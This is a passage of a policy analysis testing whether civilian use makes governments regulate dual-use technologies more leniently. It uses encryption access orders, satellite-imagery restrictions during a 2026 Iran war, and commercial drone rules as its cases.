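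A more cynical theory is that the government freed only encryption it could break. This fails to explain 1999, when the administration gave up limits on key length for most buyers, since nobody has suggested that the NSA could search 128-bit keys one by one. The theory is consistent with the 40-bit limit and with the timing of the 56-bit decision, which came in September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a DES message in 56 hours with a purpose-built machine.

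The order of events suggests that commercial demand led the United States to relax its controls. Companies pressed their case through Congress, and their best argument was foreign competition. Encryption had been a specialist product that banks bought. Once shops and software firms needed it to do business online, the controls threatened the revenue of a large American industry. The Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes the policy as evolving "just as the market for information security products has grown and changed". An agency that had just given in to industry pressure would probably describe its policy in similar terms, but the description matches the dates.

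This case reasonably supports the weak form of the claim, though the market's size and prospects mattered more than the civilian share. The government relented before most of that market existed. WhatsApp, for example, finished encrypting its billion users' messages only in 2016.

### Mass use and the demand for access

WhatsApp's encryption is end-to-end, which means only the sender and the recipient have the keys. The company can't read the messages, so it can't hand them over when a judge orders it to. In the 1990s, criminals had to seek out this kind of secrecy, but now anyone who uses WhatsApp gets it by default.

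In the illustrative model, the number of users cancels out, so growth alone shouldn't affect whether a restriction is worthwhile. But police officers and ministers see a growing number of investigations in which they have a warrant but can't read the data, rather than a ratio. Pressure for access has therefore increased, even though the lawful share of users may be higher than ever.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, lets agencies ask a communications company for voluntary help, order it to use a capability it already has, or order it to build a new one. The Act forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", and critics have argued ever since about what that phrase protects.

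### Britain's orders to Apple

The British government has gone further with Apple, whose Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to most iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the customer's own devices. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Office can issue a technical capability notice, a secret order that makes a company maintain the ability to help investigators. The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that Apple had received one. Apple then stopped offering the feature in Britain and challenged the order.

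In April 2025 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal made the bare details of that case public in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*. The order reportedly covered Americans' data too, which angered American officials. The Home Office dropped it under American pressure and issued another that covered only British users. Apple's first case ended, but a spokesperson told Computer Weekly, in *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, that the company still couldn't offer the feature in Britain. The Home Office narrowed the order because a powerful ally objected, while the number of law-abiding Britons with iPhones stayed the same.

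In August 2026 several outlets reported that Apple had gone back to court. Martin (2026), in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, and Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders* both took the story from the Financial Times, so they count as one report. Telecompaper dates the complaint to July. The tribunal has since confirmed that Apple has brought a new case. Its case page for *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) lists an Apple case with a 2026 number beside the older complaints from Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals.

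On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled in those cases that the government "has given Apple a technical capability notice", and rejected the government's argument that admitting this would damage national security. Martin reports that the judges did not decide whether the notice is lawful. They are expected to hear that question in the first half of 2027. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), by the anoni.net community, Apple disputes that the Act lets ministers regulate which security services a company may offer, and argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires.

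British customers who already had the feature will have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but as of late November Apple had set no deadline. Everyone else in the country can still use encrypted messaging apps, and iCloud with Apple holding the keys. The government defends the notice by citing terrorists, child abusers and organised crime, and says it only requires Apple to keep an ability the company has had for years. This defence rests on the gravest misuse, so its strength does not depend on how many innocent customers Apple has.

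### Scanning private messages in the European Union

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material, which opponents call Chat Control, would have extended scanning to end-to-end encrypted messages. By 2026 negotiators had provisionally removed encrypted content from the proposal, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In July 2026 the EU adopted an interim regulation that lets companies voluntarily scan unencrypted messages until 3 April 2028.

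The remaining dispute is about whose messages companies should scan. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), which published leaked documents from the talks, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to let services choose to scan everyone's messages, while Parliament wanted to require them to scan suspects' messages. In late November, Parliament was still insisting on targeted surveillance with a judge's approval, against both the Council and the Commission (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but important points were still open on 2 December (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*).

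Parliament's position is what concern for lawful users would produce, since it leaves people alone unless there is a reason to suspect them. The provisional exclusion of encrypted messages also suggests that mass use can protect a technology, at least where many users are willing to complain. But civilian share can't explain why Britain and the EU currently treat encrypted data differently, since they have similar phones, apps and criminals.

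### France, China and Russia

It also cannot account for France. Before 1999, French residents generally needed official authorisation to use strong encryption for secrecy, even at home, while Germans could use what they liked. A 1996 law offered an easier route for people who left their keys with an approved third party. In 1999 the government lifted restrictions on using keys of up to 128 bits, and in 2004 Parliament lifted the remaining restrictions on using encryption. France was not among the eight countries that made the most encryption products in Hoffman and colleagues' survey, which may be another sign that strict rules had held back the civilian market.

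GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil-liberties groups, found strong controls on domestic use in only a few countries, mostly ones "where human rights command little respect". Russia had banned unlicensed encryption by decree in 1995, and China introduced a licensing system for commercial products in 1999. Encryption now has enormous numbers of civilian users in both countries, but this hasn't brought either close to the American position. China relaxed some of its commercial rules in 2020 but kept the state's powers of inspection. Since 2016, Russian law has required messaging services to give the security service what it needs to decrypt users' messages.

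### Separate scores for export and access

The leniency scale needs a small change here because an access order binds the company that runs a service, not the person who buys it. In the last column below, voluntary cooperation scores 1 and a power to compel a company scores 3. For export, a one-time product review followed by sales reports scores 2, even though the firm has to wait for the review.

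| Regime | Export | Use and sale at home | Access to content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, before 1983 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| United States, 1994, general products above 40 bits | 3 | 0 | 1 (Clipper) |
| United States, end of 2000 | 2 for most private buyers, 4 for embargoed countries | 0 | 0 |
| France, before 1999 | 3 | 3 | 3 for keys left with a third party |
| Australia, since 2018 | 0 for mass-market products, otherwise up to 3 | 0 | 3 |
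| Britain, 2026 | 0 for mass-market products, otherwise up to 3 | 4 for Apple's feature, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| European Union, 2026 | 0 for mass-market products, otherwise up to 3 | 0 | 1 for scanning unencrypted messages |

The EU's last score covers only its common scanning rules, as member states have their own laws on police access. Even so, export rules have become much looser since the 1980s, while Australia and Britain have acquired strong powers over encrypted services at home. Regulators feared that foreign governments would use exported ciphers, but those governments could get encryption elsewhere or write their own. When regulators worry about encrypted phones, the feared user is a suspect at home, and a court can easily reach the company that made the phone. Both sets of rules apply to much the same products with much the same civilian share, so that share can't explain why export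 rules loosened and domestic rules tightened.

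## Satellite imagery: one technology under different governments

A satellite captures the same detail whichever government licenses it, and its owner can sell the images worldwide. The main difference between states is the law. Many imagery laws depend on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 metres a house is a blur, while at 30 centimetres an analyst can tell a car from a lorry.

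### Farmers, insurers and defence ministries

The great majority of people who use satellite imagery are civilians. Google said in 2011 that people had downloaded Google Earth, which relies heavily on commercial satellites, more than a billion times. Most paying customers are probably civilian too. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites, had just under 1,000 customers in early 2025. The world has fewer than 200 defence ministries, so most of those customers must have been other kinds of customer, even if some were defence contractors. *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, mentions media organisations, commodity traders, insurers and researchers.

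The picture is very different when measured by revenue. DigitalGlobe, now part of Vantor, earned nearly two-thirds of its revenue from the American government in 2015. In 2022 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, gave the same business a contract worth up to $3.2 billion over ten years. Planet began with a more civilian customer base, but CJR reports that defence and intelligence work is now the fastest-growing part of its business and grew by more than 50% last year.

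Government spending on satellite imagery doesn't measure military use, because some of it is civilian. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026), for example, announces a sale to Germany's interior ministry, which will share the images among civil authorities. The number of images sold doesn't show the dominant use either, because a company can sell the same image to a farmer and an army.

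The claim predicts lenient regulation of satellite imagery if dominant use is measured by users, but much stricter regulation if it is measured by revenue. A satellite company whose biggest customer is the government also has much less reason to fight it than software companies had in the 1990s.

### American licences and foreign competitors

The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires anyone who operates a private imaging satellite from the United States to have a licence from the Commerce Department, which delegated licensing to NOAA. Russia began selling images with 2-metre resolution the same year, and American companies wanted to compete. President Clinton's directive of March 1994 let them apply to sell images with a resolution of about 1 metre. It promised favourable treatment for satellites whose performance foreign sellers already matched or planned to match.

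The directive also set out what the industry calls shutter control, under which the government could make a company limit what it collected or sold whenever the secretary of defense or the secretary of state decided that national security, international obligations or foreign policy required it. Licences also capped resolution, and for years American companies could not sell images sharper than 50 centimetres to ordinary customers. In 2014 the Commerce Department lowered the limit to 25 centimetres, after DigitalGlobe complained that foreign rivals were catching up.

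The department replaced this system in 2020. An early draft had sorted satellites into low and high risk, but the final rule has three tiers based on whether customers can get comparable images elsewhere:

- Tier 1 is for satellites whose images customers can already match from sources outside American licensing. These have the fewest conditions and are exempt from shutter control.
- Tier 2 is for satellites whose images only other American licensees can match. The government can order these companies to limit collection or sales temporarily.
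- Tier 3 is for satellites whose images nobody else sells. They face the same orders, along with extra conditions that generally expire after three years at most.

If a start-up launched the first satellite to sell 10-centimetre images, it would begin in Tier 3. If a second American company matched it, both would move to Tier 2, and once a French or Chinese company did so, both would move to Tier 1. The law applies a test of foreign availability and does not consider the mix of users, so the start-up's tier would be the same whether it sold only to farmers or only to armies.

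Congress had already applied the same principle to a single country. The Kyl–Bingaman amendment of 1996 bars American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from foreign commercial sources. Kruczek (2026), in *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, calls it the only restriction of its kind in American law. Officials set the limit at 2 metres. European and South Korean companies were selling sharper images of Israel by 2012, but this foreign supply did not lead officials to loosen the rule until about eight years later. In 2020 they lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already sold images better than the old limit allowed.

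### Five other governments

Other states that license imaging satellites have drawn their lines in different places. The last two columns apply the leniency scale to peacetime rules.

| State | Main rules | What they cover | Power to restrict | Operators | Image sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1992 Act, 2020 rule | All private systems, in three tiers | Limit collection or sales in Tiers 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 for most images, 4 for the sharpest of Israel |
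| Germany | Satellite Data Security Act, 2007 | Optical images of 2.5 m or sharper, radar of 3 m or sharper | Refuse sensitive sales, demand priority service in a crisis | 3 | 3 |
| Canada | Remote Sensing Space Systems Act, 2005 | All systems, whatever their resolution | Interrupt operations, demand priority service | 3 | Up to 3, depending on the licence |
| India | Space policy of 2023, detailed norms of 2024 | Strictest for images of 30 cm or sharper | Refuse authorisation | 3 | 2, or 3 for the sharpest images |
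| Japan | Remote sensing data act, 2016 | Optical satellites of 2 m or sharper, radar of 3 m or sharper | Ban supply for a set area and period | 3 | 3 for fresh raw data and the sharpest images, otherwise 0 |
| Israel | Defence Export Control Act, 2007 | No published threshold | Refuse or limit an export licence | 3 | 3 |

Germany and the United States differ most in how they treat a routine sale. A German seller has to check each request for a sharp image, considering how detailed the image is, what place it shows, how recent it is and who wants it. If an insurer wants a month-old picture of hail damage in Bavaria, the seller can probably deliver it at once. If an unfamiliar company wants this morning's picture of an air base, the seller may need a permit from the export-control office. An American seller usually has no such duty, but the government can restrict images of a whole region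 if the satellite is in Tier 2 or 3.

Germany uses an end-user control that examines individual requests, which spares lawful customers. The American approach takes less work to run in ordinary times but is much less selective in a crisis. The two countries are allies whose companies compete for many of the same buyers, so a difference in civilian share is unlikely to explain why Germany checks sales and the United States mostly doesn't.

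India's rules better fit the explanation that states relax controls on what is already available abroad. In 2001 the Indian government screened images sharper than 5.8 metres. It changed that threshold to 1 metre in 2011, and now sets the threshold for its strictest procedure at 30 centimetres. When it made each of the last two changes, foreign companies were already selling images at least as sharp as the new threshold.

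All six states score 3 for operators, which is stricter than one would expect from the number of users. States can regulate the technology through the few companies that fly satellites of this quality, so someone who buys a picture of her own farm does not have to deal with the paperwork. The rules affect buyers only when the state wants a picture withheld.

### Planet Labs and the war with Iran

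On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which struck back at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf states. News organisations had commercial images of the damage almost immediately. On 2 March, according to CJR, CNN published a picture of an operations centre in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members, before the Pentagon had given details of the strike. Planet then restricted its images in steps:

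| Date in 2026 | What Planet did |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Delayed new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours |
| 9–11 March | Extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Withheld images of the region indefinitely, back to 9 March |
| By early July | Reopened about 250,000 images taken from 9 March onward |
| November | Had still only partly restored access to images of the Middle East |

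Sources differ on the date of the second step. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) describes a note to customers of 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March. Planet said it decided on both delays itself, after talking to experts inside and outside government. Payload's *Planet Labs Extends Middle East Space Imagery Restrictions* commented that the company had "just proved that dual use doesn't necessarily mean equal priority".

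In April the request came from the government. Planet told customers, in an email obtained by CJR, that Washington had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery" in a designated area. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reported for Reuters that Planet expected the policy to last until the conflict ended and would meanwhile release pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Kruczek points out that Planet did not say who would decide what was in the public interest. The hold covered Planet's daily pictures, at 3 to 5 metre resolution, as well as its sharpest ones.

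Vantor told Reuters that the government hadn't contacted it. The company had its own controls on who could order new images or buy old ones of places where American and allied forces were operating or under attack. The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war* reported that Vantor promised in March that these controls would not delay images for journalists in its news programme, though it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. According to CJR, Vantor had occasionally released images from the Gulf to the public, but stopped within days of an early March blog post about the value of widely available imagery. Four smaller American providers did not answer CJR's questions.

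Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) describes the partial reopening, which let the BBC examine damage at Iranian military sites. But the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs wrote in a New York Times opinion piece in November that high-resolution images of the region had been hard to get for much of the year. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that they found the restrictions had covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as areas with American troops. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still described the limits as in place on 30 November.

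### Why a request and not an order?

The government has never formally used shutter control, and the 2020 rule may help explain why it didn't start in 2026. European companies sell images as sharp as Planet's best, so some of Planet's satellites may belong in Tier 1, where the government has no power to issue a shutter-control order. But no foreign company photographs nearly all the world's land every day, and how often a satellite returns is part of the test for comparable data. Even for a satellite in Tier 2 or 3, an order would have to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". An indefinite hold on much of the Middle East would have been hard to justify under that limit.

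A request also gives opponents nothing obvious to challenge in court. Daniel Bernstein could sue over his encryption code because officials had refused him permission to publish it, whereas Planet agreed to the government's request. CJR considers shutter control itself well protected from a First Amendment challenge because the order would go to a satellite company rather than a newspaper. No court has had to decide the question, since the government has never issued such an order.

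Planet had reasons to agree to the hold. Ballinger observes that a request from a company's largest customer carries considerable weight. Kruczek reports that Planet won a $12.8 million intelligence contract for monitoring ships and that its share price rose more than 16% in the days around the announcement. Investors apparently expected the war to bring in more government business than the hold would cost. This doesn't prove that Planet acted for the money, but its revenue figures predict its behaviour much better than its number of customers does.

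### What reporters lost

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people. President Trump denied that the United States was responsible. Reporters used Planet's satellite images to show damage to the school and the military compound next to it, and video to identify the missile as a Tomahawk. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that open sources were "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that an American military investigation later concluded that the United States had fired the missile.

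A delay matters most in the first few days after a strike. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, told GIJN that a two-week wait slows verification and forces investigators to qualify their findings. Iran had also imposed a strict internet blackout (Michigan Public, 2026), so people on the ground could send out few pictures of their own. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), another account of the New York Times piece, reports that humanitarian groups lost a way to assess camps and displaced people's needs.

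Reporters found substitutes. To count the damage to American bases, The Washington Post started with satellite pictures that Iran had published. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), the Post located 128 of these and checked 109 against images from Copernicus, the European Union's free earth-observation programme. It found damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the American government had acknowledged. Others bought pictures from Airbus, which charges in the low hundreds of dollars for each one. The restrictions made this work slower and less certain but did not stop it.

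### Did withholding the images protect soldiers?

The security argument is serious. Officials and members of Congress feared that Iran would use commercial images to find American troops, and Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its data to target allied personnel and civilians. In September, Middle East Monitor's *US links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed 3 soldiers* (2026) reported a case of this kind.

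That report supports the fear, but it weakens the case for restricting American images because the images it describes were Chinese. The same outlet's *Russian satellites likely gave Iran targeting edge against US assets* (2026) points to Russia as a second foreign source. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with imagery, one of which had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. CJR had found no evidence by then that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, though Shakil mentions specialists who thought Iran might be getting commercial images through other adversaries of the United States. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the U.S. Office of Space Commerce, said that after American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. By his account,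 the restrictions may have hurt journalists and aid groups more than they hurt Iran.

Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepted the case for some delay. He told CJR that two weeks "solves the targeting problem" and suspected that embarrassment explained the indefinite hold. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, was similarly suspicious. She said in Gohd (2026), *'It probably will start a precedent'*, that the hold seemed to affect what Americans could learn about the war more than the war itself.

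Lair's point is strongest for troops, ships and aircraft, because they move. It is weaker for a radar or a fuel depot, since a two-week-old picture could still show an attacker which buildings had survived. But that risk doesn't easily explain why the hold had no end date or why it included Gaza. Planet's stated aim of protecting allied forces could cover Israeli soldiers there, so the inclusion of Gaza doesn't prove a cover-up. The government could have answered some of these doubts, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies declined to comment or didn't respond.

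In five weeks, Planet went from selling fresh images to withholding them, though the civilian share of its customers had not collapsed. The change came because its own government had gone to war, and possible harm to that government's forces now mattered more than inconvenience to everyone else.

### Other governments did similar things

The European Union was not fighting Iran, and Copernicus is a civil programme that gives its images away. Even so, Kelevitch writes that by mid-July Europe had delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a formal American diplomatic request. In November the EU confirmed that it restricts some of its images, and Libnanews' *Images satellites* (2026) reports an investigation that documented a 24-hour lag for Gaza and the West Bank. A day's delay is far milder than an indefinite hold, and the difference fits the two governments' stakes in the war. It does not contradict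 an explanation based on revenue, because Copernicus has almost none. The European case shows fairly clearly that an almost entirely civilian user base did not prevent restrictions.

Ukraine signed an agreement with unnamed satellite companies in 2024 to limit images of its territory, because it feared Russia would use them. In 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to images the US government had bought, during a pause in aid. American suppliers then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites, according to CJR.

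The 2026 restrictions may have strengthened that interest in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates now has five radar satellites with 25-centimetre resolution, which Washington can't switch off, though a Finnish company helped make them. Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact in August with Turkey and Pakistan, both of which have imaging satellites. Kelevitch warns that such countries still depend on foreign parts, launches or permission. But if they become independent suppliers, the next American request to withhold images will accomplish less, and under the 2020 rule more American satellites could qualify for Tier 1.

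### Buying every picture of Afghanistan

When American air strikes on Afghanistan began in October 2001, only one commercial satellite, Ikonos, could photograph the country at 1-metre resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of Afghanistan, initially for a little over $1.9 million, according to Kruczek. This was an easier way to control images of the war than a government order, which other customers could have challenged. Reporters Without Borders called the deal "disguised censorship", while an executive at Space Imaging, which operated Ikonos, called it "a wonderful business transaction".

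By 2026 there were too many satellites for the government to buy up all their images. It could ask American companies to hold back theirs, but it couldn't count on Airbus or a Chinese supplier to comply. The market was much more civilian than in 2001, at least in the number of people who relied on it. This didn't make the government more permissive, but foreign competition made the restriction easier to get around.

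In the table below, the first score is for the legal rule on image sales, and the second is for the conditions most customers actually faced.

| Wartime practice | How it worked | Legal rule | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ikonos over Afghanistan, 2001 | Exclusive government purchase | 0 | 4 |
| Planet, March 2026 | Company's own delay | 0 | No step on the scale fits |
| Planet, from April 2026 | Government request | 1 | 4 for new images of the region |
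| Vantor, 2026 | Company's own controls | 0 | 3 or 4, depending on the customer |

The scale has no step for delays, which might hardly affect a researcher who studies forests but could ruin a news story. If one reads only the law, the scale also makes American wartime policy look like voluntary guidance. Anyone who scored imagery on its written rules would find the regime fairly lenient for buyers and would miss both occasions when most of them lost access.

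That gap between law and practice may narrow. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government. Ballinger and Toombs think the plan could give officials more leverage over what those companies sell to other customers. A rule applied through government contracts would bind a company because of its military customers, no matter how many farmers and insurers it also served.

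## Commercial drones: what states did after misuse and war

Most civilian drones are small battery-powered aircraft that people use to take photographs, survey land or spray crops. Some of the same models have dropped grenades on soldiers. The best-known incidents have dates, so researchers can check which rules changed afterwards, how quickly, and for whom.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, counted 837,513 drone registrations in November 2025, of which 453,635 were commercial and 371,334 recreational (*Drones by the Numbers*, 2025). By contrast, when the register reached a million drones in January 2018, the Flight Safety Foundation reported that hobbyists operated 878,000 of them.

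A business registers each drone, but a hobbyist registers once for all their drones, and recreational drones under 250 grams don't need registration. Most pilots are probably still hobbyists, since the FAA has issued 1.2 million certificates for its recreational safety test and certified about 480,000 remote pilots. The commercial fleet is still growing, though new commercial registrations fell from 135,000 in 2024 to about 126,000 in 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA reports lower drone commercial registrations but stronger forecast growth*.

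The vast majority of drone users are civilians, but most drones may not be civilian. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, more than five times the number of drone registrations in the United States. Workshops build many of these attack drones from parts that hobbyists also buy, so whether commercial drones are mostly civilian depends partly on whether a drone assembled for one attack counts as commercial.

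### More hobbyists, more rules

For decades, Americans who flew model aircraft had only a voluntary 1981 FAA circular to follow. In 2012, Congress barred the agency from writing new rules for most of them. Then cheap quadcopters arrived, and in December 2015 the FAA began to require registration. A court struck down the requirement for hobbyists in 2017 because it violated the 2012 law, but Congress restored it that December. In 2018, Congress repealed the 2012 exemption and added a safety test for recreational flyers.

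Hobbyists lost their lenient treatment as their numbers grew, which is the reverse of what the claim predicts. They lost it because a large civilian market increases the risk of accidents even if nobody misuses the product. A well-meaning beginner can fly a drone into a helicopter, and this is more likely with a million beginners than with a few thousand.

By contrast, the rules for businesses loosened. Before 2016, businesses needed individual permission from the FAA to fly drones. Under Part 107, the rule for small drones, anyone who passes a test can now fly a drone of less than 55 pounds for work, generally within sight and below 400 feet. Flying in controlled airspace near an airport requires further permission, which an automated system can grant in seconds. A study that Unmanned Airspace describes drew on 688,716 of these permissions from the first eleven months of 2025, more than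 twenty times the number of dual-use export applications that American officials processed in the whole year. A licensing system can evidently handle a mass market if a computer can decide applications by checking a map.

Since March 2024 the FAA has also enforced a remote identification rule. Drones that need registration must generally broadcast an ID, their location and that of the pilot or take-off point. Police can use the signal to find a careless pilot, but an attacker can build a drone that doesn't send one.

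The FAA has yet to issue Part 108, a dedicated rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency proposed the rule in August 2025 and had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under White House review on 3 December. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to help emergency services, infrastructure inspectors and delivery companies. The main dispute is between two civilian groups, drone operators and pilots of crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to these drones in some circumstances, though not near airports or over the most densely populated areas.

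The European Union's rules, which have applied since the end of 2020, don't distinguish between hobbyists and businesses. They sort flights by risk:

- Open flights need no permission. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms and stay in sight and below 120 metres, and most operators have to register.
- Specific flights, such as most of those beyond sight, usually need approval from a national authority after a risk assessment.
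- Certified flights, such as those that carry passengers, come under rules much like those for crewed aircraft.

A wedding photographer and a teenager with the same drone therefore face the same requirements. The system does not cover military and police flights, so the civilian share of drone use does not affect the category.

### What changed after each incident

The following changes came after attacks, an airport closure and a war. The delay is the time between each event and the date the response took effect.

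| Event | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly drone bomb in Iraq, October 2016 | US agencies gain powers to disable threatening drones, October 2018 | 2 years |
| Gatwick airport closure, December 2018 | Larger no-fly zones around British airports, March 2019 | 12 weeks |
| | New police powers, April 2021 | 28 months |
| Attack on Abu Dhabi, January 2022 | United Arab Emirates bans recreational flying | 5 days |
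| Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | EU bans exports of drone engines to Russia, December 2022 | 10 months |
| | Chinese export controls on drones and parts, September 2023 | 18 months |
| | US restrictions on foreign-made drones, December 2025 | 46 months |

In October 2016 a booby-trapped drone belonging to the armed group Islamic State killed two Kurdish fighters near Mosul. Within months the group was dropping grenades from shop-bought quadcopters. The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, reacted faster than most governments. In early 2017 it added much of Iraq and Syria to the no-fly zones in its drones' software, though determined users could get around this. In August 2017 the UN Security Council condemned the supply of drones to the group.

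The American law of 2018 let the justice and homeland security departments jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten protected sites, but customers could still buy a drone without explaining what it was for. A wish to spare lawful buyers could explain this, but so could a belief that checking buyers in American shops wouldn't stop fighters in Iraq.

Reported drone sightings shut the runway at Gatwick, London's second-busiest airport, on and off for about 33 hours just before Christmas 2018, disrupting some 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police never found the drone or the culprit, and they released the two people they had arrested without charge. Britain soon extended its one-kilometre no-fly zones around airports to about five kilometres along runway approaches. Compulsory registration and an online test followed in November 2019, but the government had legislated for both before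 the closure, so Gatwick can't have caused them. The closure affected the rules on where people could fly drones much more than the rules on which drones they could buy.

### China's controls on drones and parts

The Russian and Ukrainian armies both came to depend on civilian drones and Chinese components. In April 2022 DJI suspended business in both countries, but resellers kept supplying them. In September 2023 China's commerce ministry introduced broader controls, which required export licences for certain engines, lasers, radios and anti-drone equipment, and temporarily for some consumer drones. It also banned the export of any civilian drone for military purposes.

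A year later it dropped the temporary controls on consumer drones and tightened those on parts such as infrared cameras. Exporters still had to refuse to sell unlisted drones if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer had a military or terrorist purpose.

Of the reactions to the war, China's is probably the best support for the weak form of the claim, because it eased restrictions on ordinary customers but kept a control on military end use. Still, both armies kept flying drones with many Chinese parts. A motor or camera looks the same whether it is going into a civilian or a military drone, and an exporter may sell it to a trading company several steps away from the front.

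China's export controls may cover information as well as goods. In a notice, the FCC, the American telecommunications regulator, describes trying to question XAG, a Chinese drone maker (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). XAG asked for 60 more days on two questions because it needed to find out whether Chinese export law allowed it to answer them.

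### American limits on foreign-made drones

That regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has to approve most devices that contain a radio before anyone can sell them in the United States. On 22 December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, including motors and batteries, to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. The FCC can't approve new models of listed equipment.

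The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reproduces the national security finding behind the decision. The agencies that made the finding called drones "inherently dual-use". They worried about spying, attacks on crowds at the World Cup and the Olympics, and foreign makers' ability to disable drones through software updates. They cited the damage that cheap commercial drones had done in Ukraine and Gaza, and also wanted an American drone industry that could meet wartime demand. The war in Ukraine was therefore one of several reasons for the decision, which came nearly four years after the invasion.

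The listing was strict only for new models. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops could go on importing and selling models the agency had already approved, and owners could keep flying them. In January 2026 the FCC exempted equipment on a list that the Pentagon had vetted, along with products that met a "Buy American" standard, which requires a drone to be assembled in the United States with at least 65% of its components, by value, made there. These exemptions were due to expire at the start of 2027, but the FCC later extended them to 2028. Toy drones became exempt in June.

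In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of some approved models too. One proposal named XAG and eight other companies. The FCC suspected the eight of selling copies of blacklisted equipment, and none of them had answered its letters. If the suspicion was correct, a rule based on a maker's name had been easy to evade.

The other proposal, FCC (2026), covered "military-grade" foreign drones. A drone would qualify if it weighed at least 55 pounds, could spray pesticide, carried a thermal camera or a laser scanner, was specially designed to incorporate a military article, or could fly in a coordinated swarm. Docking stations would also qualify. Crop-spraying drones, fire brigades' thermal-camera drones and light-show drones would therefore count as military-grade, even if no army had bought those models.

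The FCC considered civilian users and reasoned that the economic cost would be small, because most individual operators fly for recreation and are unlikely to use such equipment. The agency thus used the burden argument for leniency to decide which civilians it could restrict. Farmers, surveyors and firefighters are also civilian users, but there are fewer of them than hobbyists.

Professional drone users objected to the FCC's proposed ban. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reported that the public could comment until 2 September. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* describes opposition from sheriffs as well as farmers. People who are content with a proposal seldom write in, so that figure is a poor measure of public opinion, but it shows that professional users will organise when they stand to lose their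 equipment. The proposal did offer them some protection, as it would have given sellers 180 days to stop and let owners keep using their drones.

### Is this just a trade war?

Techdirt's *The Trump FCC’s Chinese Drone Ban* (2026) dismisses the restrictions as protectionism, and much evidence supports that view. The restrictions apply to drones from allied countries as well as China. In its July notice, the FCC counts new investment in American factories as a benefit of the policy and expects more to follow from "the loss of foreign-produced supply". A terrorist could attack a stadium as easily with an American drone as with a Chinese one, so the fear of attacks can't justify a rule based on a drone's origin. The fear of spying can justify such a rule, but then it is odd that millions of people may keep flying the drones they already own.

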